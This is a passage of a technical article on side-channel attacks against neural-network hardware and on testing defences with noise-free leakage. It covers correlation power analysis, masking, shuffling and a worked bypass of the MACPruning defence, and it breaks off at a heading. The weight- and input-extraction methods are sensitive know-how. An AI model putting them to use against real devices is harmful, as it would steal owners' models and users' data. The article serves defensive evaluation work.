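# Testing side-channel defences of AI models against an attacker with noise-free traces

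## Side channels of deployed models and the defences against them

A side channel is an unintended route by which a computation leaks information about the data it handles. A processor draws slightly more power for some values than for others and takes longer over some operations, so anyone who measures the power or the time learns something about those values without reading them from memory. Cryptographers have studied such attacks since the 1990s, mainly because they expose secret keys. Neural networks are open to the same attacks, since a trained network on a chip performs a long series of multiplications by numbers that its owner wants to keep secret. One way to test the defences that designers have developed is to assume perfect, or noise-free, leakage. The evaluator calculates exactly what the side channel should reveal, gives the attacker those values with no measurement error, and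 checks whether the defence still holds.

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on neural networks, separates physical side channels (timing, power use, electromagnetic emission) from logical ones such as patterns of memory access. Power and electromagnetic attacks usually require an attacker close to the device with a probe. On a shared cloud machine, another program can monitor the processor's cache instead.

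Another side channel of models used over the internet is their network traffic. Chat services send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides what each piece contains but not its length, because the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets from 28 language models and trained classifiers to pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% only when they find every such conversation with no false alarms.

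In all these cases the attacker only watches. Attacks that tamper with the device, for instance by injecting faults, are a separate subject.

### What an attacker wants

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. An attacker who has the weights and the architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of the layers, can copy the model without paying to train it. The architecture is valuable in itself, and stealing the weights usually depends on knowing it. Every weight-stealing attack that Horváth and colleagues surveyed either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker knew it. Users' inputs, such as a medical scan or a question to a chatbot, are harder to steal than weights. Weights stay the same from run to run, so an attacker can measure them thousands of times, but a security camera never produces exactly the same frame twice, so the attacker may have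 only one measurement of each frame.

In machine learning, "adversarial attack" often means making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. Here it means any attack by an adversary, including side-channel attacks. Information stolen through a side channel makes adversarial examples easier to produce. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals and "black-box" if the attacker has none. A white-box attacker can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker commonly trains a substitute model to imitate the target, makes the examples on the substitute and hopes that they fool the target too.

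How often adversarial examples made on a substitute model also fool the target depends on how alike the two models are. An attacker can make them more alike by recovering the target's architecture through a side channel and using it for the substitute, as *Mercury* (2023) describes. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), which recovers the architecture from a graphics processor's magnetic field, examples from such substitutes succeeded about as often as those from white-box substitutes. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a transfer rate between 90% and 99% for a side-channel copy of one small network, depending on how the examples were made.

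In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret and Sentieys (2023) stole only the logits of a digit classifier on a microcontroller, the scores for each class from which it picks an answer. They assumed an attacker who cannot see the logits directly, so they read them from the chip's electromagnetic emission and used them to guide changes to the classifier's inputs. All the resulting examples fooled the classifier, compared with 57% of those made using a substitute network. This comparison slightly favours the method, because it builds each example on the target itself. The method also took 1.9 million requests, compared with 6,000 for the substitute.

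### Traces, leakage models and noise

A trace is the record of a side channel during one run of the model. For power or electromagnetic emission, it is a list of readings. In Coqueret and Sentieys's work, each trace held 31,000 readings and covered only the last step of the network. A leakage model is the attacker's assumption about what the readings depend on, expressed as a function that takes the data inside the chip and returns the quantity the side channel should reveal.

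Two common leakage models are Hamming weight and Hamming distance. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it, so 1011 has a Hamming weight of 3. This model suits simple microcontrollers, which reset their data wires to 0 before each instruction, because the power they use then depends on how many wires change to 1. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change between two successive values. For example, a register that goes from 0110 to 0011 changes its second and fourth bits, a distance of 2. This model suits hardware that overwrites one result with the next, such as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Both models are simplifications, and the attacker chooses between them based on experience with the type of chip.

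Real readings also contain a lot that is unrelated to the secret. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the exploitable part of the power consumption divided by the variance of the noise. The Hamming weight of a random byte has a variance of 2, so if the noise has a variance of 20 in the same units, the ratio is 0.1. Some of the noise comes from the instruments and the surroundings, and an attacker can reduce it by repeating a run on the same data and averaging the readings. The rest comes from other parts of the chip working at the same time. If those parts process the same data on every repeat, their contribution stays the same, so averaging does not remove it.

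### Correlation power analysis

Correlation power analysis (CPA) turns these pieces into an attack. The attacker runs the model on known inputs *x* and records a trace *t* for each. For every value *w* that the secret weight might have, the attacker multiplies *w* by each input and takes the Hamming weight (HW) of the product, which gives a predicted leakage for each run. The attacker then keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the traces:

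$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \left|\rho\big(t, \mathrm{HW}(x \cdot w)\big)\right|$$

Here ρ is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 when they have no linear relation. A small example with two candidates, 3 and 5, shows the arithmetic.

| Known input | Input × 3, in binary | Hamming weight | Input × 5, in binary | Hamming weight |
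|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 101 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 | 1010 | 2 |
| 3 | 1001 | 2 | 1111 | 4 |
| 5 | 1111 | 4 | 11001 | 3 |
| 7 | 10101 | 3 | 100011 | 3 |

If the secret weight is 3 and there is no noise, the readings are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3. The predictions for 3 match them perfectly, while the predictions for 5 have a correlation of only 0.20 with them. A candidate of 6 would also match perfectly, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Horváth and colleagues describe such ties as a general difficulty with this kind of arithmetic, and note that using the Hamming distance between successive running sums can give better results. Noise shrinks the correct candidate's lead, so the attacker needs more traces to detect it.

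Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied these methods from cryptography to neural networks in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. On two common microcontrollers, they counted neurons by eye in an electromagnetic trace and told the activation functions (the non-linear step after each neuron's sum) apart by their running time. They then found weights by CPA, using 1,000 traces in each case on the simpler chip. The attack recovers one layer at a time, because the outputs of each recovered layer are the known inputs to the next. They also recovered inputs from a single trace. The first layer multiplies each input value by many weights, so an attacker who knows the weights can cut one trace into 20 or more pieces and use each piece as a separate trace.

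An attacker recovering a model's weights, unlike one recovering a cryptographic key, can tolerate small errors. In one attack, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 for a true value of 0.89 and counted this as a success. Horváth and colleagues are less optimistic about copying whole networks this way, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. In their simulation, a copy of the image classifier MobileNet kept its accuracy above 78% only if the recovered weights correlated with the true ones at more than 0.9994, a level the published attacks had not reached. They expect less accurate weights to be enough for making adversarial examples. A defence that leaves the attacker with approximately right weights might therefore prevent copying but do little against adversarial examples.

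### The families of defence

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares that reveal it only when combined. To mask 1011, the chip might draw the random number 0110 and store it alongside 1101, which is 1011 with its bits flipped wherever 0110 has a 1. Each share on its own is random, and the chip calculates on the shares. Masking has formal proofs of security, as Batina and colleagues note, but it can slow the network down considerably.

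Shuffling runs independent operations in a new random order each time. A network's layers must run in order, but the multiplications within a layer can be shuffled, so the attacker no longer knows which weight a given moment of the trace corresponds to. Desynchronisation inserts random delays so that the same operation occurs at a different point in each trace. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes the opposite approach for timing attacks, which is to write activation functions so that their running time does not vary.

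A designer can also add noise, for instance with oscillator circuits whose power draw is unrelated to the data. This protects the model only by lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists higher power consumption as a drawback.

Architecture obfuscation changes a network's structure or execution so that its traces look like those of a different network while its outputs stay the same. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) widens, splits and deepens layers and inserts operations that add zero. *DNN-Alias* (2023) aims to make all the layers look alike in the trace. According to *ObfuNAS* (2022), earlier work judged obfuscation only by how far the recovered architecture differed from the real one. A wrong architecture can still perform well once the attacker has trained it, so *ObfuNAS* searches for obfuscations that leave the attacker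 with a less accurate network.

In network traffic, padding adds filler of random length to each packet, and batching sends several tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) in one packet. Microsoft's public account of the attack, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that OpenAI and then Microsoft's Azure added a field of random text to their streamed responses, and that Mistral did something similar. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that batching forces an observer to estimate how many tokens each packet holds. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, batching and injecting extra packets, and found that each weakened their attack but none stopped it completely. Microsoft nevertheless considers the attack on Azure no longer a practical risk. Both can be true, but Microsoft's judgement depends on how capable the attacker is, and the classifiers in *Whisper Leak* improved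 with more training data.

### When an attack fails

When an attack on a defended model fails, the evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone whether the defence worked, the measurement was too noisy or the attack was too weak.

Noise can make an attack fail even when the device has no defence. Brosch and colleagues modelled an accelerator in which many units multiply the same input by different weights at once. Even with measurement noise set to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for any one unit fell towards zero once more than 16 units ran together. If CPA failed against such a chip with masking added, that would be poor evidence that the masking worked. The trace budget, the number of traces the evaluator allows the attacker, causes the same confusion on a smaller scale. Batina and colleagues needed twice as many measurements on their second microcontroller, where the signal was weaker.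 An evaluator who kept to the first chip's budget could have mistaken the second for a protected device.

The choice of attack matters as much, because a weak attack can make a leaking value look safe. Coqueret and Sentieys tried three methods on one undefended chip, giving each the same number of traces to learn how the chip leaks. A template attack, which fits a bell curve to the readings for each possible value, had an average success rate of 66% after 11 further traces and never recovered the tenth logit. Logistic regression reached about 80% after 10 traces, and a small neural network recovered every logit within 5.

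A weak attack can also make a defended chip look secure. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) examined a network defended by shuffling. The standard leakage-detection test, which compares averages, missed points in the trace that a more sensitive test flagged. Using points chosen by the more sensitive test, CPA recovered part of a weight despite the shuffling. An evaluator with noise-free traces can rule out measurement noise as the reason for a failed attack, but still has to show that the attack was strong.

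## What perfect leakage means and what it does not

Under perfect leakage, the attacker reads the exact output of the leakage model on every run of the device. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) assumed perfect leakage to study how hard it is to steal a whole network, and they called an attacker with this ability unrealistically strong. Even without noise, a leakage model such as the Hamming weight reveals only partial information about each value.

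### The definition

Let *X* be the secret, for example a weight. Let *R* be the random numbers that the defence draws during a run, such as masks or the order of shuffled operations. The chip draws new ones on every run, and the attacker never sees them. The function *f* combines the defended computation with the leakage model. The exact leakage *L* of one run and the real trace *T* are then

$$L = f(X, R, \text{input}), \qquad T = L + \text{noise}$$

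A noise-free attacker receives *L* instead of *T*. Usually *L* is a list with one number for each moment of the run.

Without a defence there is no *R*, so the same input always gives the same *L*. With a defence, *L* can change from run to run even without noise. In the earlier example, the masked value is 1011. If the chip draws 0110, the shares are 0110 and 1101, and their exact Hamming weights are 2 and 3. If it draws 1110 on the next run, the shares are 1110 and 0101, and the weights are 3 and 2. An evaluator who removed this variation along with the noise would be testing the chip without its defence.

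*L* also includes the power drawn by untargeted units elsewhere on the chip. Brosch and colleagues call this power "algorithmic noise", but it comes from the computation itself, so a noise-free trace of the whole chip still contains it.

Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, use a similar model for side channels in general. A secret determines an intermediate value, a protection scheme turns that value into an output, and the attacker sees only the output. In one example, a server's decryption time depends on its private key. The protection scheme delays the reply, and an eavesdropper can time only the delayed reply. Wu and colleagues leave out measurement noise because independent noise cannot increase the leakage. Their protection scheme acts on a finished value, whereas masking and shuffling change the computation itself, so *R* has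 to be inside *f*.

### How an evaluator simulates noise-free traces

An observer can read the length of a network packet almost without error, but a power probe always picks up some noise. Evaluators of power and electromagnetic defences therefore calculate *L* in software. Qaiss and colleagues did so for undefended networks in these steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and run the model on each, using the true weights.
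2. Record every intermediate value. In a neural network these are mainly running sums, because each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights one after another and adds up the products.
3. Apply the leakage model to each recorded value. The resulting list of numbers is the trace for that input.
4. Give the attack the inputs and the traces, and compare the weights it recovers with the true ones.

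For a neuron with weights 3 and 9 and both inputs equal to 1, the running sums are 3 and 12, or 0011 and 1100 in binary. The Hamming-weight trace is 2, 2. The Hamming-distance trace is 2, 4, because the register starts at 0000, changes two bits to hold 0011 and then changes all four to hold 1100.

The same approach works on a chip design before manufacture. *SPARC* (2026) adds two counters to the simulated design of a processor. In each clock cycle, one counts how many secret-dependent bits are 1 and the other counts how many have just changed.

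"Exact" here means exact according to the chosen leakage model. In *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023) simulated an accelerator by counting bit changes in its multipliers, adders and registers. They compared the traces with those from a standard industry tool that works from the individual logic gates. Neither simulation contained noise, but the two sets of traces for a single multiplying unit had a correlation of at most 0.65.

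Simulations of this kind usually give the attacker a second advantage, a correct leakage model. The evaluator generates the traces with the same function that the attacker uses for predictions, so in Brosch and colleagues' simulation the right weight has a correlation of exactly 1 when only one unit runs. On a real chip, the attacker may choose the wrong function. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) examines this separately, using simulations to compare an attacker who has measured how much each bit contributes to the power consumption with one who assumes the Hamming weight.

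The choice of leakage model can decide whether an attack works. Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, attacked a real accelerator with nine multiplying units in three columns. Using 460,000 measured traces, they recovered the weights of one column with predictions based on the Hamming distance, but recovered none with predictions based on the Hamming weight.

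### Why the leakage must come from the defended computation

To test a defence, the evaluator has to record the values in step 2 while the defence is running. For masking, these values are the shares that the chip handles. If the evaluator applied the leakage model to the unmasked value 1011 instead, the attacker would read 3 on every run, and even a sound masking scheme would fail the test.

Shuffling needs similar care. A simulation that stores each reading next to its weight undoes the shuffling, so the trace must list the readings in the order the defended chip would produce them. For padded network traffic, the evaluator records each packet's length after padding.

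The evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and leave out operations that the defence adds. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real et al., 2026) recovered protected weights by exploiting a defence's own branching, whose leakage the original security analysis had not considered. A simulation that records only the results of multiplications would miss this kind of leak, even if its readings were exact.

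### Assumptions that are easy to confuse with perfect leakage

Perfect leakage does not mean unlimited traces. The trace budget is a separate choice, and an attacker after a single camera frame may have only one trace, with or without noise. More traces can matter even when there is no noise. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulation, 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to make a copy of a small image classifier that was about as accurate as the original. Even 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight exactly, partly because floating-point rounding makes neighbouring weights give the same results.

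Unlimited noisy traces are not equivalent to perfect leakage. Averaging helps only if the runs are otherwise identical, and a defence that uses fresh randomness makes them differ. The average Hamming weight of a random 4-bit share is 2 whatever the secret is, so averaging removes the useful variation along with the noise. The attacker has to study how the readings vary together, which usually takes many more traces.

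**Full knowledge of the design.** An attacker with exact readings still needs to know which values to predict. Qaiss and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, and Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the protection scheme. Neither assumption follows from the absence of noise. An evaluator could give noise-free traces to an attacker who does not know which defence the chip uses, but the result would then depend partly on keeping the defence secret. Knowing the design does not include knowing *R*. For example, the attacker may know that the chip draws a 4-bit mask but not which mask it drew.

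**White-box access to the weights.** The evaluator needs the true weights to calculate the traces, but an attacker trying to steal them must not receive them. This is easy to get partly wrong, because each prediction depends on weights earlier in the computation. In their noise-free attack, Qaiss and colleagues used the weights they had already recovered, including any errors. When they reproduced an earlier attack on graphics processors, they followed its method and supplied the true earlier weights, which they describe as a favourable setting for the attacker. White-box access can be a reasonable assumption if the secret is the user's input, and the single-trace input recovery by Batina and colleagues relied on it.

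An attacker with complete leakage would read every bit of every value. The exact Hamming weight of a byte reveals much less. For example, 70 of the 256 possible bytes have a Hamming weight of 4. If all bytes are equally likely, a reading provides on average about 2.5 of the byte's 8 bits of information.

A noise-free trace may also omit some of the values. An image classifier applies the same small grid of weights at many positions in an image, and Qaiss and colleagues at first recorded only one fixed position. With 40,000 such traces, their attack failed on VGG-11, a classifier with 11 layers. They then chose, for each weight, the position where the inputs varied most. With the same number of traces, the attack produced a copy that matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

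### A weight that exact readings cannot determine

Part of a secret can stay hidden even when the traces have no noise. For example, a chip stores a weight as a 4-bit number from 0 to 15, and the true value is 3. The attacker chooses the inputs and reads the exact Hamming weight of the product of the stored weight and the input. The register is wide enough to hold every product.

With input 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the attacker reads 4. Five weights would give this reading. With input 7, the product is 21, or 10101, and the attacker reads 3.

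| Candidate weight | Product with input 5 | Hamming weight | Product with input 7 | Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1111 | 4 | 10101 | 3 |
| 6 | 11110 | 4 | 101010 | 3 |
| 9 | 101101 | 4 | 111111 | 6 |
| 12 | 111100 | 4 | 1010100 | 3 |
| 15 | 1001011 | 4 | 1101001 | 4 |

The second reading rules out 9 and 15 and leaves 3, 6 and 12. More traces of this product cannot separate these three, whatever the input. The product with 6 is always twice the product with 3, the product with 12 is always four times the product with 3, and doubling a number never changes how many 1 bits it has.

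The next running sum can show whether the first weight is 3, 6 or 12. Suppose the chip multiplies a second input by a second weight, 9, and adds the result to the first product. The attacker first sets the first input to 0, so that the sum contains only the second product, and tries 5 and 7 as the second input. The readings are 4 and 6, and only a weight of 9 fits both. The attacker then sets both inputs to 1. If the first weight is 3, the sum is 12, or 1100 in binary, and the reading is 2. If it is 6, the sum is 15, or 1111, and the reading is 4. If it is 12, the sum is 21, or 10101, and the reading is 3. The attacker reads 2, so the first weight is 3.

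This works because doubling 9 gives 18, which does not fit in 4 bits. If the second weight were 5, the pairs (3, 5) and (6, 10) would both remain possible, because every sum from the second pair is twice the corresponding sum from the first. The attacker would need a third weight that rules out one pair, or some other way to learn one of the two weights.

The same ambiguity appears in larger simulations and in measurements. Nešković and colleagues' noise-free attack could not clearly separate a weight of 23 from 46 and 92. Once it had recovered the weights in the first column of the accelerator, those in later columns were no longer ambiguous in this way. Li and colleagues found the same problem on a real chip with three multiplying units in a row, whose weights were 120, 73 and −96. Using only the first product, their attack ranked the true value of 120 around fiftieth out of 256. They kept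 the 50 best guesses, found the best second weight for each and then the best third weight. With 20,000 traces, the correct combination ranked first.

In floating-point arithmetic, which many networks use, the tie is close but not exact. Doubling a floating-point number normally changes only its exponent, the part that sets its scale. Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct first weight with the closest wrong candidate that differed only in the exponent, and found that the Hamming weights of the products differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98% of cases. The difference varies with the input, so an attacker with noise-free traces can still find the correct weight. They expect this to be extremely hard with noisy traces.

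An attack can also discard information that the traces contain. If all the inputs to a neuron are positive, reversing the sign of all its weights changes every Hamming weight by 1, because one bit stores the sign. CPA ignores a constant difference, so it cannot tell the two sets of weights apart, although an attacker who compared the exact Hamming weights could.

### The leakage model sets the attacker's strength

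Two attackers with noise-free traces can differ greatly in what they learn. The next table shows the two runs from the example (inputs 5 and 7, true weight 3) with only the leakage model changed.

| What the attacker reads exactly | Readings | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The product itself | 15, 21 | 3 |
| Hamming weight of the product | 4, 3 | 3, 6, 12 |
| Hamming distance, with the register starting at 0 | 4, 3 | 3, 6, 12 |
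| Whether the product is zero | no, no | 1 to 15 |

The last row corresponds to the "zero-value" model in *Exploiting Load/Store Leakage of Sparse Vectors for Key Recovery in HQC* (2026), which describes an attack on a cryptographic scheme. In this model, the attacker can tell only whether a value is zero. That is enough when the positions of the zeros are the secret, but in this example the attacker would never learn more than that the weight is not 0.

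Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, used two leakage models for the same chip. In the first, power readings follow each pixel's brightness, which has 256 levels, and in the second they follow its Hamming weight, which has nine. Etim and colleagues regard the first as an optimistic upper limit and the second as physically realistic, because a chip's power use depends mainly on how many bits switch. A defence that hides pixels from an attacker who learns only Hamming weights might not hide them from one who learns exact brightness, so "secure under perfect leakage" means little unless the evaluator names the leakage model.

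The leakage model also determines whether the attacker sees values separately or only their total. Qaiss and colleagues gave their attacker a separate reading for each weight. Li and colleagues simulated their nine-unit accelerator with one reading per clock cycle, the total number of bit changes across all the units. From 460,000 noise-free traces, their attack recovered only one of the three columns of weights. It had recovered the same column from real measurements, so measurement noise could not explain why it missed the other two.

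The traces still contained information about the weights that the first attack missed. Li and colleagues next assumed an attacker who has an identical device and can set its weights. This attacker recovers the easiest column, loads its weights into the second device, measures that device on the same inputs and subtracts the new traces from the original ones. Repeating this for the next column exposed the last one. The new attack recovered all nine weights from 40,000 real, noisy traces of the target, while the first attack had failed with more than ten times as many noise-free traces.

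## Why a noise-free attacker gives a conservative test, and when the argument fails

A test is conservative if it never overstates a defence's protection, though it may understate it. Testing with noise-free traces should be conservative, because they should be at least as useful to an attacker as noisy ones. Two arguments make this precise, one about what the attacker can do and one about information. Both depend on assumptions that an evaluator can easily get wrong.

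### The attacker can add the noise

Suppose an attack recovers a weight from real traces 30% of the time. An attacker who holds the exact leakage *L* can generate random noise like that of a real probe, add it to *L* and run the same attack on the result. These traces have the same statistics as real ones, so the attack again succeeds 30% of the time. Using *L* directly may work better. The best attack on exact readings is therefore at least as good as the best attack on noisy ones.

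The attacker does not have to carry out this procedure or know what the real noise looks like, because the argument only shows that an attack on *L* with this success rate exists. It also covers attacks that need training, since an attacker who trains a neural network on traces from a similar device can add noise to those traces too.

### Noise cannot add information

The second argument uses mutual information, written I(*X*;*L*), which measures in bits how much *L* reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the secret *X* on average. If the real trace *T* depends on the secret only through *L*, the data-processing inequality applies:

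$$I(X;T) \le I(X;L)$$

The inequality also holds for a whole set of traces, as long as both sides use the same number of runs and the same known inputs.

*Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses mutual information to derive an upper limit on the success rate of any attack with a given number of traces. The derivation uses Fano's inequality, which relates the remaining uncertainty about a secret to the chance of guessing it wrongly. The limit depends on the leakage and the masking scheme, but not on the attack. In the paper's numerical tests, it reflected how well the best possible attack performed.

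### Maximal leakage

*Maximal leakage* is a related measure that asks how much the side channel improves the attacker's best guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) introduced it. The attacker first guesses without the side channel and then with it, and the gain is the second success rate divided by the first. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest gain for anything the attacker might want to learn about *X*. This sounds hard to calculate, but there is a simple formula:

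$$\text{maximal leakage} = \log_2 \sum_{l} \max_{x} P(L=l \mid X=x)$$

For each possible reading *l*, the evaluator finds the secret that makes this reading most likely, and then adds up those probabilities.

For example, a 4-bit value has 16 possibilities, so a blind guess is right 1 time in 16. An exact Hamming weight has five possible readings, from 0 to 4. The attacker guesses one matching value for each reading, so the guess is right for 5 of the 16 values. This makes a correct guess 5 times as likely, a gain of 2.32 bits. The mutual information is only 2.03 bits, which would suggest a factor of about 4.

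Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in their decryption server example. When they added random delays to the replies, mutual information understated how much the timing helped the attacker guess the private key. Maximal leakage matched this gain exactly, because they had drawn the key uniformly at random and the key alone determined the decryption time. For other secrets, maximal leakage may overstate the gain.

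Measurement noise can be left out of this calculation because it can only reduce the result. If *t* is a noisy reading, then

$$\sum_t \max_x \sum_l P(t \mid l)\,P(l \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_t \sum_l P(t \mid l)\,\max_x P(l \mid x) \;=\; \sum_l \max_x P(l \mid x)$$

The left side is the sum for the noisy trace, where the same secret must be used for all the exact readings that could have produced *t*. The middle expression allows a different secret for each exact reading, so it cannot be smaller. The noise probabilities then add up to 1 and drop out.

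The next table gives the figures for a single secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, when noise sometimes flips the reading. Wu and colleagues used the same case to compare the measures.

| Chance that noise flips the reading | Success of the best guess | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
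| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

*Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023) applies the measure to masking and derives an efficiently computable upper limit on the success of any side-channel attack.

### What the argument assumes

The mathematics is sound, but an evaluator who relies on it for a real test makes four assumptions:

- *L* contains everything that the real trace reveals about the secret.
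- For a given *L*, the noise is independent of the secret.
- The evaluator's attack is close to the best possible.
- The evaluator's attacker has at least as many traces, as good a choice of inputs and as much knowledge as a real attacker.

The data-processing inequality holds if *L* is complete and the noise is independent. The evaluator still needs the assumptions about the attack and the attacker's resources, because the inequality compares the best possible attacks under equal conditions, while a test runs one attack under conditions the evaluator chose.

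### Leakage that the model leaves out

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) shows how an analysis can go wrong when its leakage model is incomplete. It presents a defence, also called MACPruning, designed to protect image classifiers on microcontrollers with little overhead. CPA recovers a neuron's weights in order, because predicting each running sum requires the weights before it. MACPruning disrupts that order in the first layer by making the chip ignore a random selection of pixels on every run and skip the multiplications that use them. Classifiers tolerate some missing pixels, and the chip always processes the pixels that matter most for accuracy. In one configuration, the defence reduced the accuracy of the classifier MobileNetV2 by 1.72% in relative terms and increased its running time by 0.61%. Ding and colleagues compare that running-time increase with 18% for shuffling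 and 127% for masking in earlier work.

Skipping makes CPA harder in three ways. A skipped multiplication leaks nothing about its weight on that run. Each skip also shifts the later multiplications earlier in the trace, so a given moment corresponds to different weights on different runs. Finally, the running sum depends on which earlier multiplications the chip skipped, which the attacker does not know.

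Ding and colleagues calculated how much this should help. Let *p* be the probability that the chip processes a pixel. The chip carries out the *j*th multiplication after any one particular pattern of earlier skips in at most *p* · max(*p*, 1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1) of the runs. The usable signal shrinks by this factor, and the number of traces the attacker needs grows with its inverse square:

$$R = \frac{1}{\left[\,p \cdot \max(p,\,1-p)^{\,j-1}\right]^2}$$

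With *p* = 0.5, *R* is 4 to the power *j*, so an attacker should need 1,024 times as many traces for the fifth weight as without the defence. Electromagnetic measurements on a real microcontroller agreed well with the formula.

They also considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack for it. This attacker could combine all the patterns of skips that put a given multiplication at the same moment. With *p* = 0.5, *R* then reaches 1,000 only at about the 160th weight. The first layer of MobileNetV2 has 864 weights, and Ding and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 70% of them to reproduce what the layer does. They presented this calculation as an upper bound on what any adaptive attack could use.

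The bound only covered leakage through the Hamming weights of the running sums. The chip also has to check before each multiplication whether to skip it. When Ding and colleagues calculated the defence's overhead, they counted 1 clock cycle for a skipped multiplication and 10 to 12 for one the chip carried out. They treated this difference as a matter of speed and did not include it in the security analysis.

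Casalino and colleagues showed that an attacker can use it. Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They ran it on a Cortex-M4, the same type of processor, with a small network whose protected layer had five neurons. In the measured traces, the program's three possible paths had different lengths and shapes: an important pixel, a less important pixel that the chip processed, and a less important pixel that it skipped. The attack used these differences before applying CPA:

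1. Find the pattern for each path, using knowledge of the code and the processor.
2. Move along each trace and label every segment with the pattern that fits best.
3. Set the skipped pixels to zero in the attacker's copy of the input, so that the predicted running sums match those on the chip.
4. Cut out the segments for important pixels and join them, so that the same weight appears at the same place in every trace.

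Casalino and colleagues targeted seven weights in each neuron, leaving out the first because of the kind of tie that made 3, 6 and 12 indistinguishable in the earlier example. On the undefended network, CPA recovered 34 of the 35 weights from 50,000 traces. With MACPruning on, it recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights. After the four preparatory steps, it recovered 24 of those 25 from the same traces. It had also missed the remaining weight on the undefended network.

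The attack also recovered all the less important weights among its targets, although the joined traces should have contained nothing about them. The processor leaked information about a weight during the next multiplication as well. To confirm this, Casalino and colleagues separated the runs in which the chip used the weight from those in which it skipped the weight, and could recover the weight only from the runs that used it. They suspect the leak comes from how the processor carries out its multiply-and-add instruction internally.

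These results are limited because Casalino and colleagues tested their own version of the defence and assumed, when attacking each weight, that the attacker already knew all the earlier ones. The 96% is therefore a success rate for individual weights, and a real attacker's errors could build up along the neuron. The researchers also argue, without an experiment, that rewriting the code to avoid branches would not protect MACPruning. They reason that skipping a multiplication would still look different from performing it, and that a pixel the chip never skips over many runs is probably important.

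Although this attack used noisy measured traces, it shows what an incomplete leakage model leaves out. If *L* covers only the running sums, *T* contains useful information that *L* lacks, and the inequality no longer applies.

Such a gap is hard to notice because the length of a segment does not depend on the value of the weight, so an evaluator who checked the timing alone for a link to the weights would find none. But the length reveals the chip's random choices, *R* in the definition of *L*, which the attacker needs in order to predict the running sums. Adding the duration of each step to *L* closes this gap. Extra readings never weaken the attacker, who can ignore them, but an evaluator can only add the kinds of leakage they know about.

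### Noise that contains part of the secret

The argument still holds if the noise depends on *L*. For example, a probe may be less accurate when the chip draws more power, but an attacker who knows *L* can imitate that too. The argument fails if the noise carries information about the secret that *L* does not contain. This can happen when the evaluator has mislabelled part of the leakage as noise.

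One way to make this mistake is to treat the average reading for each value of the secret as the signal and all variation around it as noise. Masking makes that variation informative. Suppose a chip stores a secret bit as two shares, a random bit and that same bit XORed with the secret. The shares are always equal if the secret is 0 and always different if it is 1. Each share averages 0.5 in both cases, so the averages don't depend on the secret, but the covariance of the two readings (a measure of how they vary together) is +0.25 for a secret of 0 and −0.25 for a secret of 1.

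Kim, Picek and colleagues took account of this in *Make Some Noise*, a 2019 paper on attacking encryption chips. Their template attack normally used the same covariance for every value of the secret. For a masked chip, they fitted a separate covariance for each value because the covariance could contain information about the key. In their traces from the masked chip, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.8 for someone who knew the masks and almost 0 for someone who did not. Their neural network still narrowed down the key as it received more traces.

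*L* as defined earlier avoids the problem because it includes the readings of both shares. It also includes the power drawn by other multiplying units, whose weights are secret too.

### Attacks that are too weak

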